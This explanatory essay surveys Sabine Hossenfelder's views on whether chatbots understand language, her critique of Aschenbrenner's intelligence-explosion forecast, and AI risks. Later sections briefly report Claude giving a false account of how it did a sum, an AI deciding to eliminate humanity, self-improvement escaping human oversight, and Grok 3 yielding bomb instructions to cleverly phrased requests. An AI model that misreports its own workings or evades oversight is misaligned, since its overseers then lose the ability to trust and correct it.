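# Sabine Hossenfelder on whether chatbots understand, and on the risks of AI

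## March 2023: the argument that chatbots understand part of what they say

Sabine Hossenfelder is a German theoretical physicist. She earned her doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2003 and spent about two decades in academic research. According to her website, she has written more than 80 papers, on subjects from quantum gravity to astrophysics. She is best known for her YouTube channel, where she explains new research and attacks what she sees as bad habits in physics. The channel had about one million subscribers in September 2023, 1.71 million when FirstPrinciples profiled her, and 1.79 million by September 2026. AI is not her speciality. When George Hopkin interviewed her in 2023 for *Hello, Computer*, a series of conversations about AI, the Lifeboat Foundation billed the episode as the perspective of a "very-educated layman".

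The chatbots Hossenfelder discusses run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) until the outputs fit the examples. Much of the public argument about LLMs concerns possible future artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hossenfelder came to these subjects through the older question of whether a machine that talks understands anything it says.

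On 11 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hossenfelder published a 22-minute video called *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain.* A user named AlexDeM copied its description into *Sabine Hossenfelder* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's forum. In the description, she writes that she used to think such systems "are actually pretty dumb" and now thinks that "they do understand some of what they do, if not very much". The fullest written record of her argument is a machine-made summary by TwinMind, a note-taking service, published under the video's title. A second summary, by Summify, agrees with it on the main steps, so the outline is fairly reliable, but the summaries may not convey her emphasis and jokes accurately.

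### The Chinese Room and the quantum room

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980 to dispute the idea that running the right program could be enough for a mind. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. The person receives slips of Chinese writing, matches the shapes against the rules, and sends out answers in Chinese. A reader outside would think a fluent speaker had written them. The person understands none of it, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position because it also only handles symbols by rule.

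Philosophers have two standard replies to Searle's argument. One is that the person, rulebook and paper together might understand Chinese even if no part does. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World?*, similarly says that no single neuron in his brain understands machine learning, though he hopes all of them together do. The other reply is that the room lacks the physical contact with things that gives words their meaning. According to TwinMind, Hossenfelder thought both replies missed the point. She objected that Searle's rulebook, as she read it, amounted to a lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers, and that LLMs do not work like that.

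That reading is too narrow, because Searle's rulebook stands for any program. With enough paper and time, a person could work through every multiplication and addition in a neural network by hand without learning any Chinese. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, treats ChatGPT as a real Chinese Room and argues that anyone who denies that the person in the room understands must also deny that the chatbot does. To resist this, Hossenfelder has to say that the whole system can understand even if the part that does the arithmetic doesn't, which is the reply about the whole room that she had set aside.

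Hossenfelder drew her own argument from physics, suggesting that quantum mechanics is also a Chinese Room. Its rulebook consists of equations and instructions that turn a question about an experiment into a prediction, and often a computer does the work instead of a physicist. She thought physicists do understand the answers, because they have used the equations so many times that they have a working model in their heads. But they cannot put that model into everyday language, which has no words that match the equations, and the metaphors of popular science stop making sense when people take them literally.

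In the thread *Searle's "Chinese Room"*, a user of the Scanalyst forum summarized the argument as the claim that LLMs understand at least to the extent that people understand quantum mechanics when they use its equations to make correct predictions. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American, also went from Searle to quantum mechanics, and found the conclusion disturbing. The comparison can support either view, depending on what "understand" means. Someone who believes that physicists only apply equations mechanically will decide that nobody understands quantum mechanics, chatbots included.

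### A model inside the machine

Hossenfelder said that to understand a thing is to have a useful internal model of it, one that is reasonably correct and can be used to answer questions about the real thing. In her example, a person's model of a cow includes that it has four legs, moos, gives milk and stands in meadows. She also described the link between model and reality mathematically, as an isomorphism, or one-to-one map.

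To be useful, such a map must also preserve relations. For example, numbers *f(x)* assigned to cities *x* are a model of "further north" if *x* lies north of *y* exactly when *f(x)* > *f(y)*. Anyone who has them can then tell which of two cities is further north by comparing the cities' numbers. In a strict isomorphism, every such comparison would have to be correct. Hossenfelder wanted only reasonable correctness, which makes understanding a matter of degree and allows for the "part of" in her title.

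A model's structure alone does not determine what it is a model of, however. The same numbers that order a hundred cities by latitude could also order a hundred people by height. A poster in *Why ChatGPT doesn't understand*, a Straight Dope message board thread that is not about Hossenfelder, made this old logical point against chatbots. On this argument, a system may learn from text how terms relate to each other, but nothing in that pattern determines which things the terms refer to, and further description only adds more pattern.

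In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn gives a definition close to Hossenfelder's, with a clause that addresses the gap. He holds that an agent understands a property of a system when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, and when stable "bridge principles" connect the model to its target. These principles fix which part of the model corresponds to which part of the world. For a chatbot that learned from text alone, any such connection is made through what people have written.

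Hossenfelder used primary-school multiplication to explain how one could tell whether a system has a model. A multiplication table up to 10 × 10 has no entry for 12 × 13, so a child who knows only the table can't find the answer, while one who understands the rule can calculate 12 × 10 + 12 × 3 = 120 + 36 = 156. She argued that neural networks, like the second child, extract patterns from examples and apply them to new cases. According to TwinMind, she was more confident that neural networks understand than that the average first-grader does. In 2025 she still said that AI is not truly creative.

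The next step in Hossenfelder's argument is weak. She granted that questions and answers alone cannot distinguish a model from a lookup table. This is right, since somebody could have stored a table that covers any finite list of products an examiner chooses. To get around this, she argued that people programmed and trained these networks and so know that they are not lookup tables, which means a model of the subject must be somewhere in the weights.

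Knowing that a system is a trained neural network isn't enough to tell whether it has learned a general rule or memorised its examples. Engineers choose the architecture and the goal of training, but not how the network meets that goal, and storing the answers is one way to meet it. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters on examples with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the data perfectly, which they could do only by memorising, since random labels follow no rule. Networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real.

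Arithmetic is an even closer test of her example. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported on networks that learned certain mathematical operations and came to internalise the general structure of the numbers, a phenomenon researchers call grokking. In a typical case, the network first gets its training examples right and fails on the rest, much as a child with a memorised table would. After a great deal more training, it starts to get the rest right as well. The same network can therefore move from memorising a table to having the rule, and its makers can't tell which stage it has reached from how they built it. They have to test it on problems they held back or examine its internal workings, and researchers have since done both.

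Hossenfelder could have made a better argument from size. A table of all products of two 20-digit numbers needs about 10<sup>40</sup> entries. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of twenty words, and although most are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to list. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, had 175 billion weights, roughly 10<sup>11</sup>, so it could not have handled new sentences by looking each one up whole. Freeborn's definition of a real pattern uses a similar idea: some description of the pattern must be shorter than a full listing of the data and predict clearly better than chance. But the size argument rules out only the crudest alternative to understanding, a complete lookup table. A system might also get by on memorised fragments and interpolation between them, which would not require an impossible amount of storage.

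Showing that a network has a model requires looking for one, and a few researchers had already begun. Some months before the video, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT on sequences of moves from Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. As Ng describes the work, the network was given only strings of moves such as "d3 c5 f6", with no information about the board or the rules. It became fairly good at predicting the next move. Li's team then examined its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an answer, and found that they could read the current board position from them. When they altered the activations to encode a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network had a model of the board and used it.

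Ng has little doubt that LLMs build models of the world in the same way, and points out that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. That is a long extrapolation from a game with 64 squares and a complete set of rules, and Freeborn does not make it. Freeborn separates the question of whether LLMs understand human language from the question of whether that gives them an understanding of the world, because the two need different evidence. In simpler cases, from geometry, algebra and game dynamics, Freeborn finds understanding that is real but "fractured", made up of locally reliable pieces with few general principles to join them. Hossenfelder's "part of what they say" is a fair description of that, even though her argument for it is missing a central step.

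Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, denies that chatbots understand even part of what they say. In 2021, she and her co-authors introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together linguistic forms by probability "without any reference to meaning", as quoted in the blog post *linguist vs chatbots*. She made the case again in a public debate in March 2025, reported in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). She argued that people using language draw on context and cues from the speaker as well as on words, while LLMs train only on the form of the words, and that a chatbot seems to make sense because its human readers are making sense of it. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, replied that one can judge a system's understanding only by interacting with it and probing how deep that understanding goes.

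Hossenfelder agrees with Bender that conversation cannot settle whether chatbots understand. Bender concludes that anyone who claims they do must provide extraordinary evidence, including access to the data needed to verify the claim. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a reason for that caution in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers withheld the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because their wording happened to correlate with the right answers.

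Othello-GPT, however, counts against the strongest version of Bender's case. The network was trained only on form, as lists of moves, and it developed an internal representation of the board. The result isn't decisive, because a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, whereas sentences determine the state of the world much more loosely.

### Toronto, Windsor and a pair of particles

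Hossenfelder made a similar point about language. People invented it, she said, to exchange information about their internal models, and writing carries less of that information than speech. A network that learns from text picks up how words go together but misses much of the rest. It can learn that what goes up must come down, which captures something of Newton's gravity, without any knowledge of physics. Image generators have a similar problem because they learn from flat pictures without a three-dimensional model of the body. At the time, they produced people with three arms.

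Some viewers thought this conceded too little. In the *Searle's "Chinese Room"* thread, one user described a mother who says "apple" as she picks one up in a shop. Her son connects the word with the apple's colour and scent as well as with other words. This user argued that AIs experience nothing and so cannot grasp what words mean, however convincing their output becomes. Another user answered that a brain also receives information about the world only as electrical signals from the sense organs, so there is no obvious reason why a suitable artificial network could not do what a brain does with such signals.

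The dispute is partly about the definition of understanding. Hossenfelder thinks a chatbot that lacks experience is missing information, so its model is poorer and it makes more mistakes. The first user thinks a chatbot without experience understands nothing at all. No output could count as evidence against that view, so Hossenfelder's tests can't challenge it.

In the best known of those tests, she asked ChatGPT whether Windsor in England or Toronto in Canada lies further north. It gave both latitudes correctly, 51.5 degrees north for Windsor and 43.7 for Toronto, but concluded that Toronto was further north. She thought it got this wrong because it had only relations between words and lacked a three-dimensional model of the Earth, which would have made the error easy to fix.

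This seems doubtful, because once the two latitudes are on the screen, anyone who knows that the larger number is farther north and that 51.5 is larger than 43.7 can answer without a globe. AlexDeM repeated the test with London in place of Windsor and got the same mistake. Over five responses, ChatGPT switched its answer three times. In the second response it correctly stated that a higher latitude means farther north, but in the third it broke that rule again. ChatGPT had the right numbers and the right rule but applied them only some of the time, which fits Freeborn's picture of fragments better than the idea that it lacks a globe.

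AlexDeM also objected that Hossenfelder had tested only the default ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI offered other models that let users adjust the "temperature", which controls how often a program picks a less likely next word. AlexDeM thought ChatGPT's fixed setting suited casual chat better than science. The objection is partly fair, because a single answer from a program with built-in randomness is weak evidence. But AlexDeM got the same error when rerunning the question on ChatGPT, and the post doesn't include a test of the question on the other models.

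Her physics question was about two entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated. If their spins always come out opposite and someone flips the first, nothing happens to the second. The two spins now come out the same, but no measurement on the second particle alone would reveal the flip. ChatGPT got this wrong, and Hossenfelder noted that many popular accounts of quantum mechanics do too. This suggests a different kind of failure from the one about Toronto. The network may have learned quite accurately what people write about entanglement, which is often false. She advised against trusting ChatGPT on quantum mechanics until it was fluent in LaTeX, the typesetting language physicists use for equations. She thought it excellent for English grammar and for finding a technical term from a vague description.

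These results are from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current systems. The blog post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how o3, a later OpenAI model, identified the exact beach in California where a photograph was taken, though this is a different task from ordering two cities by latitude. The change is larger in mathematics. By July 2026 an AI had solved the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine's interviewer, Steven Strogatz, said it had joined two parts of mathematics in a way that had hardly been tried. A system that can do this has a good deal of the fluency in equations that Hossenfelder was waiting for.

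One user in AlexDeM's thread called the video one of Hossenfelder's worst and said that she never made the point in its title. The Scanalyst user who summarised the video complained of pointless images and popping sounds. A few comments on two forums cannot show how most of her large audience received the video.

### Forecasts, and a remark about extinction

Hossenfelder closed with predictions, and in the video's description she admits that she was "freely speculating" by then. She predicted that people would turn to personalised AI for financial advice and relationship counselling. Those who could pay would get good systems, others would get free ones that made questionable suggestions, and large companies and governments would keep the best. She considered it guaranteed that this would widen the wealth gap. She also expected AI-generated human avatars to fill YouTube, but not for long,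 because there was little money in it and viewers would come to value authenticity. She thought her German accent might yet become an asset. A second OpenAI forum thread, *Sabine Hossenfelder* (2023), preserves the description of a follow-up on 6 May, in which she promised more "wild speculation".

The forecast about paid and free systems was safe, as OpenAI had begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions the month before. The predicted effect on wealth is much harder to check, because an economist would have to separate the effect of AI from the other causes of wealth inequality. The prediction about avatars is the easiest to test, since one can count such videos and see whether the number rises and then falls, although she gave no date by which it should fall.

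She also expected computers to become conscious eventually, because she saw nothing magic about the human brain, only connections that process information. She said nobody can yet check whether a computer is conscious, because its output does not reveal consciousness and nobody knows what to look for inside. Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness* recounts that the journalist Deni Béchard asked several chatbots whether they were conscious. Most answered that they were not, and Anthropic's Claude 4 answered that it was not sure. By Hossenfelder's reasoning, neither answer is evidence of whether a chatbot is conscious.

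In TwinMind's paraphrase, Hossenfelder also said that humans are creating an intelligent species different from their own, and that they risk causing their own extinction by doing so, which they would deserve. It is hard to tell from a summary how seriously she meant this. She seems to have offered no mechanism for extinction and no estimate of its probability. Her argument about understanding does not supply either, since a system can have a good model of the world without any tendency to harm the people in it. In June 2024, she forecast superhuman AI soon but no intelligence explosion.

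## June 2024: superhuman AI soon, but no intelligence explosion

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his mid-twenties whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". He predicted AGI by 2027 and, soon afterwards, an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that begins once AI can improve AI. Hossenfelder spent a weekend reading it and replied on 20 June in the science magazine Nautilus, with *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). She also made a ten-minute video version, which TwinMind lists as *Is the Intelligence-Explosion Near?*

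She noted that Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI and so stood to gain if people believed him, but she accepted most of his forecast. He expected progress from larger computing clusters, better algorithms and what he called "unhobbling", which meant removing limitations such as the lack of memory or access to computing tools. She agreed and added symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules of logic. She thought AI would soon outsmart people, more because the human brain is slow and constantly makes mistakes than because AI is clever. Soon after that, she wrote, AI would do research on itself and improve its own algorithms.

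Part of this second prediction has come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that AI agents take on hours of work at a time. It adds that no AI can yet design and build its own successor. The amount of code is also an imperfect measure of progress.

Some critics would say Hossenfelder granted too much. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who was not responding to her, argues in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that nobody knows how to make current AI powerful enough to build cutting-edge systems by itself. His evidence was that the best coding models struggled to get beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true.

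Hossenfelder expected AGI to bring huge progress in science, because it could read all the papers that no human has time for. It might notice that a drug that failed against one illness could treat another, or that somebody had already solved a hard mathematical problem in a different field. She disagreed with Aschenbrenner only about the intelligence explosion, because she thought he had underestimated two limits, energy and data.

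### A hundred power plants

Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion dollars. Hossenfelder pointed out that a typical power plant delivers about 1 gigawatt. She thought anyone who believed in a 100-gigawatt cluster and a robot workforce within six years had lost touch with the real world. She was sarcastic about his claim that about 1,200 new natural gas wells made the cluster "surprisingly doable".

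Aschenbrenner did more of the arithmetic than Hossenfelder's essay suggests. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he calculates that 40 rigs drilling three wells a month each would finish the wells in under a year. He thought the turbines would be harder, with the plants costing about $100 billion and taking two years to build. The cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of what the United States generates. He called power probably the biggest supply constraint, so he and Hossenfelder disagreed only about how quickly the country could overcome it.

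He also thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or for AGI if that turned out harder than he expected. Hossenfelder doesn't mention this. If nobody can build 100 gigawatts of power capacity by 2030, that counts against the last stage of his forecast but hardly affects the beginning of the explosion.

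So far the build-out is roughly on his schedule. He forecast that the largest cluster of 2026 would need about 1 gigawatt. *You Can't Download a Megawatt*, by the investment firm Stonepeak, puts the needs of Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2 gigawatts. Stonepeak is not the most careful source, but even half that figure would match the forecast.

Going from 2 gigawatts to a single 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030, however, looks very unlikely, and Hossenfelder was probably right on this point. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell a combined total of about 100 gigawatts over five years, across all their customers. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that the whole AI industry is likely to need 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity.

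### More from the same chips

Her argument is weaker where it moves from power to ability. What an AI system can do depends on how much computation goes into it and on how well its algorithms use that computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured both. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, *C*, and fitted the equation

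*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They found *k* ≈ 0.168, and *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a given level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. If that continued for three years, the same chips on the same power supply would do the work of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as many. A limit on power is therefore not by itself a limit on ability.

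A factor of 216 adds only about 0.9 points on this scale, because ability rises with the logarithm of computation. That is slightly less than the 1.05 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5. The leading models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year from better algorithms and more hardware together. On these estimates, freezing hardware completely would slow progress by a little under half. Steady progress would become an explosion only if the yearly gain itself kept growing.

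The estimate is also very uncertain. Ho and his co-authors had to estimate *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the results range from no yearly gain to a 50-fold gain. Over three years, that compounds to anything from no gain to a 125,000-fold gain. They assume the gain is the same for small and large training runs, but they lacked the data to test this. They also count training data as part of a model's "recipe", so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from better data.

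Newer figures from inside Anthropic are consistent with the central estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) highlights his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

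The final training run of a leading model does not require a new power station. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. At the 1 kilowatt per chip that Aschenbrenner allows, they would draw 32 megawatts, about a thirtieth of the output of Hossenfelder's typical power plant. Companies need far more power than this for experiments and for serving customers.

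### Chips for experiments

A better version of the energy argument, which Hossenfelder did not give, is that researchers find new algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup>, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, ten times as much labour with no extra chips makes research about 3.5 times as fast.

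The other question is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) measures this with *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, causing an explosion, while progress slows down if *r* is below 1.

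Combining the two models raises the threshold for an explosion. When AI labour doubles on a fixed stock of chips, research input rises by only 46 per cent, because 2<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.46. *r* then has to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A shortage of power would therefore make an explosion less likely, but would not rule it out.

Davidson also considers whether past gains may overstate what researchers could achieve with hardware held constant. Those gains were made while hardware was growing, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. He thinks the effect is probably small and wants AI companies to publish the figures needed to check this.

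The best available evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It studied Anthropic in October 2026 and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, which also speed up research. Outsiders can't easily check either figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

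A doubling in the speed of progress may not come from a feedback loop. In November 2026, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that progress at OpenAI had also doubled in speed once, in 2024. The company had just introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later. A feedback loop should keep accelerating progress, so the next year or two of data will be more informative than this year's.

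### Data, robots and permits

The second limit Hossenfelder saw was data. However good its algorithm, she wrote, a computer "can't learn from what isn't there". LLMs had already learned from much of the text online, and she thought new web pages would mostly keep them up to date without making them better. They lacked people's tacit knowledge and information about the properties of physical objects that video does not reveal.

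In some fields this has been less of a limit than she expected. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so an AI system can attempt many problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, without anyone having written down the solutions. This is called reinforcement learning. It now follows the training on text, and Kaplan says it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Mathematics, where AI later produced results, is one of the fields where such checks are possible.

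Her point still holds where checking an answer requires a laboratory, a body or a long wait, such as whether a drug works or how to pick up a wet glass. In 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a position close to hers in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that better data is the foundation of progress in algorithms, and that AI companies pay up to millions of dollars for new training data. He described robotics as "a slow grind". He also expected that AI progress would not visibly accelerate. METR's findings now make that doubtful for at least one company.

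Aschenbrenner proposed solving the data problem by sending out robots to collect data. AI would solve the remaining problems of robotics, and the first robots would build factories to make more robots, until self-replicating factories covered the Nevada desert. Hossenfelder asked what the robots would build the factories from. If other robots mined the materials, those robots would have to come from factories too.

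Machines already help to make machines, and existing factories could build the first robots, so this circularity doesn't rule out a robot revolution. But she argued that it would be slow, because to make much more of one advanced product, an economy has to make more of every component that goes into it, and people have to approve the plans and move the materials. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took years and spent $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. She thought the robot revolution would take "decades at best".

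Long waits for equipment are good evidence for Hossenfelder's view. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard of his forecasts, reports that waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years. But xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in four months, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Instead of waiting for a grid connection, xAI brought in its own gas turbines and engines on trucks.

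Speed also depends on the country. In a 2025 policy paper, Anthropic said China had added more than 400 gigawatts to its grid in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States, and asked the US government for faster environmental reviews. Aschenbrenner blamed permits and climate commitments for much of the delay. So some of the slowness Hossenfelder described comes from rules that a government could change. Changing them wouldn't produce a self-replicating robot factory, but a comparison with CERN can't support a claim as strong as "decades at best."

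She ended with three predictions that had failed. In 1960 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon speculated that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1970s the cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky thought human-level machine intelligence was a few years away. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected the singularity, an older name for the intelligence explosion, within 30 years. Hossenfelder concluded that people at the frontier of research vastly overestimate how fast the world can change.

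Simon and Minsky were wrong about human-level AI, which Hossenfelder herself thought was near. If their record counts against Aschenbrenner's prediction of an intelligence explosion, it counts against her forecast too. Her list also includes only failed predictions. One of Aschenbrenner's shorter-term predictions, that the next generation or two of models would solve a difficult test of science questions, came true in about 18 months.

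### Governments, misuse and alignment

Hossenfelder largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about the risks. She thought governments greatly underestimated how much power a superintelligence would give its owner, because otherwise they would not let private companies develop one with almost no restrictions. She predicted that once governments realized this, they would quickly try to take control of any AGI within reach and severely limit its use. People might then need security clearance for the most demanding queries. She stressed that she did not want this to happen.

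The US government's first big step was in the opposite direction. In her early 2025 video *"I'm pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" says OpenAI researcher*, Hossenfelder reported that President Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI risks, according to TwinMind's summary. The order had required safety tests for systems that posed risks to national security, the economy or public safety.

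At the end of 2026, private companies still controlled the leading American systems. Kaplan's article was a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies agree on limits and each commit not to pass them until it could monitor its systems well enough. METR could study Anthropic only on terms that let the company remove non-public information from the report. This suggests that two and a half years of rapid progress were not enough to make governments act as Hossenfelder expected. It does not refute her forecast, because she gave no date and made it depend on governments recognising what AGI could do.

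She called alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, a serious problem but not the most urgent one. She wrote that people should worry first about humans who would abuse a superintelligent AI to rule the world, and then about the AI trying to do so itself. This order makes sense for the systems of 2024, because a criminal can do harm with a tool that has no aims of its own. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because a would-be dictator needs a system that reliably follows orders, so somebody would have to solve much of the alignment problem before this kind of misuse became possible.

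People who expect faster change than she does often share her concern about misuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. It lists AI-enabled autocracies and new weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, and argues that preparing for AGI means more than aligning it.

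Her own forecast that AI will improve its own algorithms is a reason to give alignment a higher priority. If one system designs the next, a fault in its aims could carry over to its successors while people understand less and less of how they work. Anthropic names loss of human control as a risk of such self-improvement, and Kaplan wants to prevent self-improvement without human oversight.

Hossenfelder had discussed these dangers before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. Her video "AI development worries me" was already circulating on 30 May 2024. Another video, *Human Extinction: What Are the Risks?*, probably dates from 2022 or 2023, around the time of her March 2023 remark that humans risked extinction by creating another intelligent species. A repost of its description, *Human Extinction* (2025), is dated 23 December 2025, but the description calls *Existential Physics*, published in August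 2022, her new book.

According to Summify's *Human Extinction*, a machine-made summary, Hossenfelder treated AI as one of four man-made dangers, along with nuclear war, climate change and biotechnology. She said an AI able to sustain itself might have interests that conflict with human survival and decide to eliminate humanity. She doubted that this was imminent, because advanced AI was moving towards larger supercomputers that are difficult to maintain and belong to companies or governments. She concluded that human stupidity was the greatest risk.

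Hossenfelder doubted an AI takeover because the machines are too big and too dependent on people, and she later doubted an intelligence explosion for a similar reason. Better algorithms weaken both arguments because they reduce the size of the computer needed to train a system of any given ability.

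## 2025: warnings that AI is underestimated, and doubts that it is creative

In June 2024 Hossenfelder expected AI to outsmart people soon. During 2025 she came to doubt that LLMs could do it, though she still praised them as tools. She was publishing five videos a week, some of them reviews of the latest announcements, and her tone varied a lot from one to the next.

In late February she made a video about a busy week in AI, which is summarised in *AI rapidly gets smarter and makes some of us dumber* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. She described xAI's new model Grok 3, which beat its rivals on most benchmarks but still made things up and would explain how to build a bomb if a user phrased the request cleverly. She also described Google's "AI co-scientist", a program that supervises six others while they propose, criticise and revise research hypotheses. The part about people getting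 dumber came from a Microsoft study of 319 people who used AI at work, which found that those with high confidence in AI did less critical thinking. The study doesn't show that AI made anyone dumber, since people who think less critically may also be quicker to trust it.

On LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called Hossenfelder's video a "low quality secondary-source video" by someone whose expertise had little to do with AI, and was harsher about the post. Another user found only a high-level summary with nothing interesting in it. Neither pointed to a mistake in what she said about AI.

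On 22 March, in *The Path to AGI is Coming Into View* (2025), Hossenfelder noted that many developers thought AGI was at most a few years away, and described what she expected to happen next. Two and a half weeks later she was much less impressed.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Her video of 8 April, *New Research Reveals How AI "Thinks" (It Doesn't)* (2025), was about a paper in which Anthropic's researchers traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and altered the model's internal states to see what changed. According to *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short notice on DeepLearning.AI's forum, they found that Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry, uses the same concepts across languages, and does mental arithmetic along parallel paths. The method captured only part of the model's computation.

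Hossenfelder picked out the arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. If the estimate only places the sum between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the answer must be 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), which gets her first name wrong, quotes her as saying that Claude was "free-associating numbers until the right one just sort of vibes into place". She said its false explanation showed that it had no self-awareness. She thought self-awareness was a precondition for consciousness, so she concluded that the model was "nowhere near conscious".

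"Free-associating" is an unfair description of the method. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the two paths together give the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough, even for sums that never appeared in the training data. In 2023 Hossenfelder said that a child who can work out a product missing from the multiplication table has understood something. By that standard, the Anthropic paper is better evidence for her earlier claim that chatbots understand part of what they say than for the "It Doesn't" in her new title.

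The false explanation is more serious, but people give false explanations too. The blogger recalls an experiment in which the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children to crawl about ten metres and then describe how they had done it. Four-year-olds typically said that they moved one arm, then the other, then one leg, then the other. In fact they had moved one arm, then the opposite leg, then the other arm, then the other leg, and children could not describe this correctly until they were about seven. Yet the four-year-olds were certainly conscious. The blogger agrees with Hossenfelder that Claude isn't conscious, but gives a different reason, that LLMs lack the kind of architecture that produces consciousness in brains.

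Hossenfelder could reply that by self-awareness she means something more basic than knowing how one crawls. But Claude's mistake about addition is a failure to know how it does something, so it would then be little evidence of whether Claude is self-aware in the more basic sense.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also doubts that humans know how they do sums in their heads. In *Your Chatbot Says It Might Be Conscious. Should You Believe It?*, he guesses that a chatbot describing its conscious experience is more likely than not making it up, and adds that researchers are beginning to be able to test this. In one test, Anthropic's researchers inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its own state. In some cases the model detected the insertion and named the concept. Hossenfelder had said that Claude's account of what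 it does is completely disconnected from what it actually does, which was true of the sum but isn't true in general.

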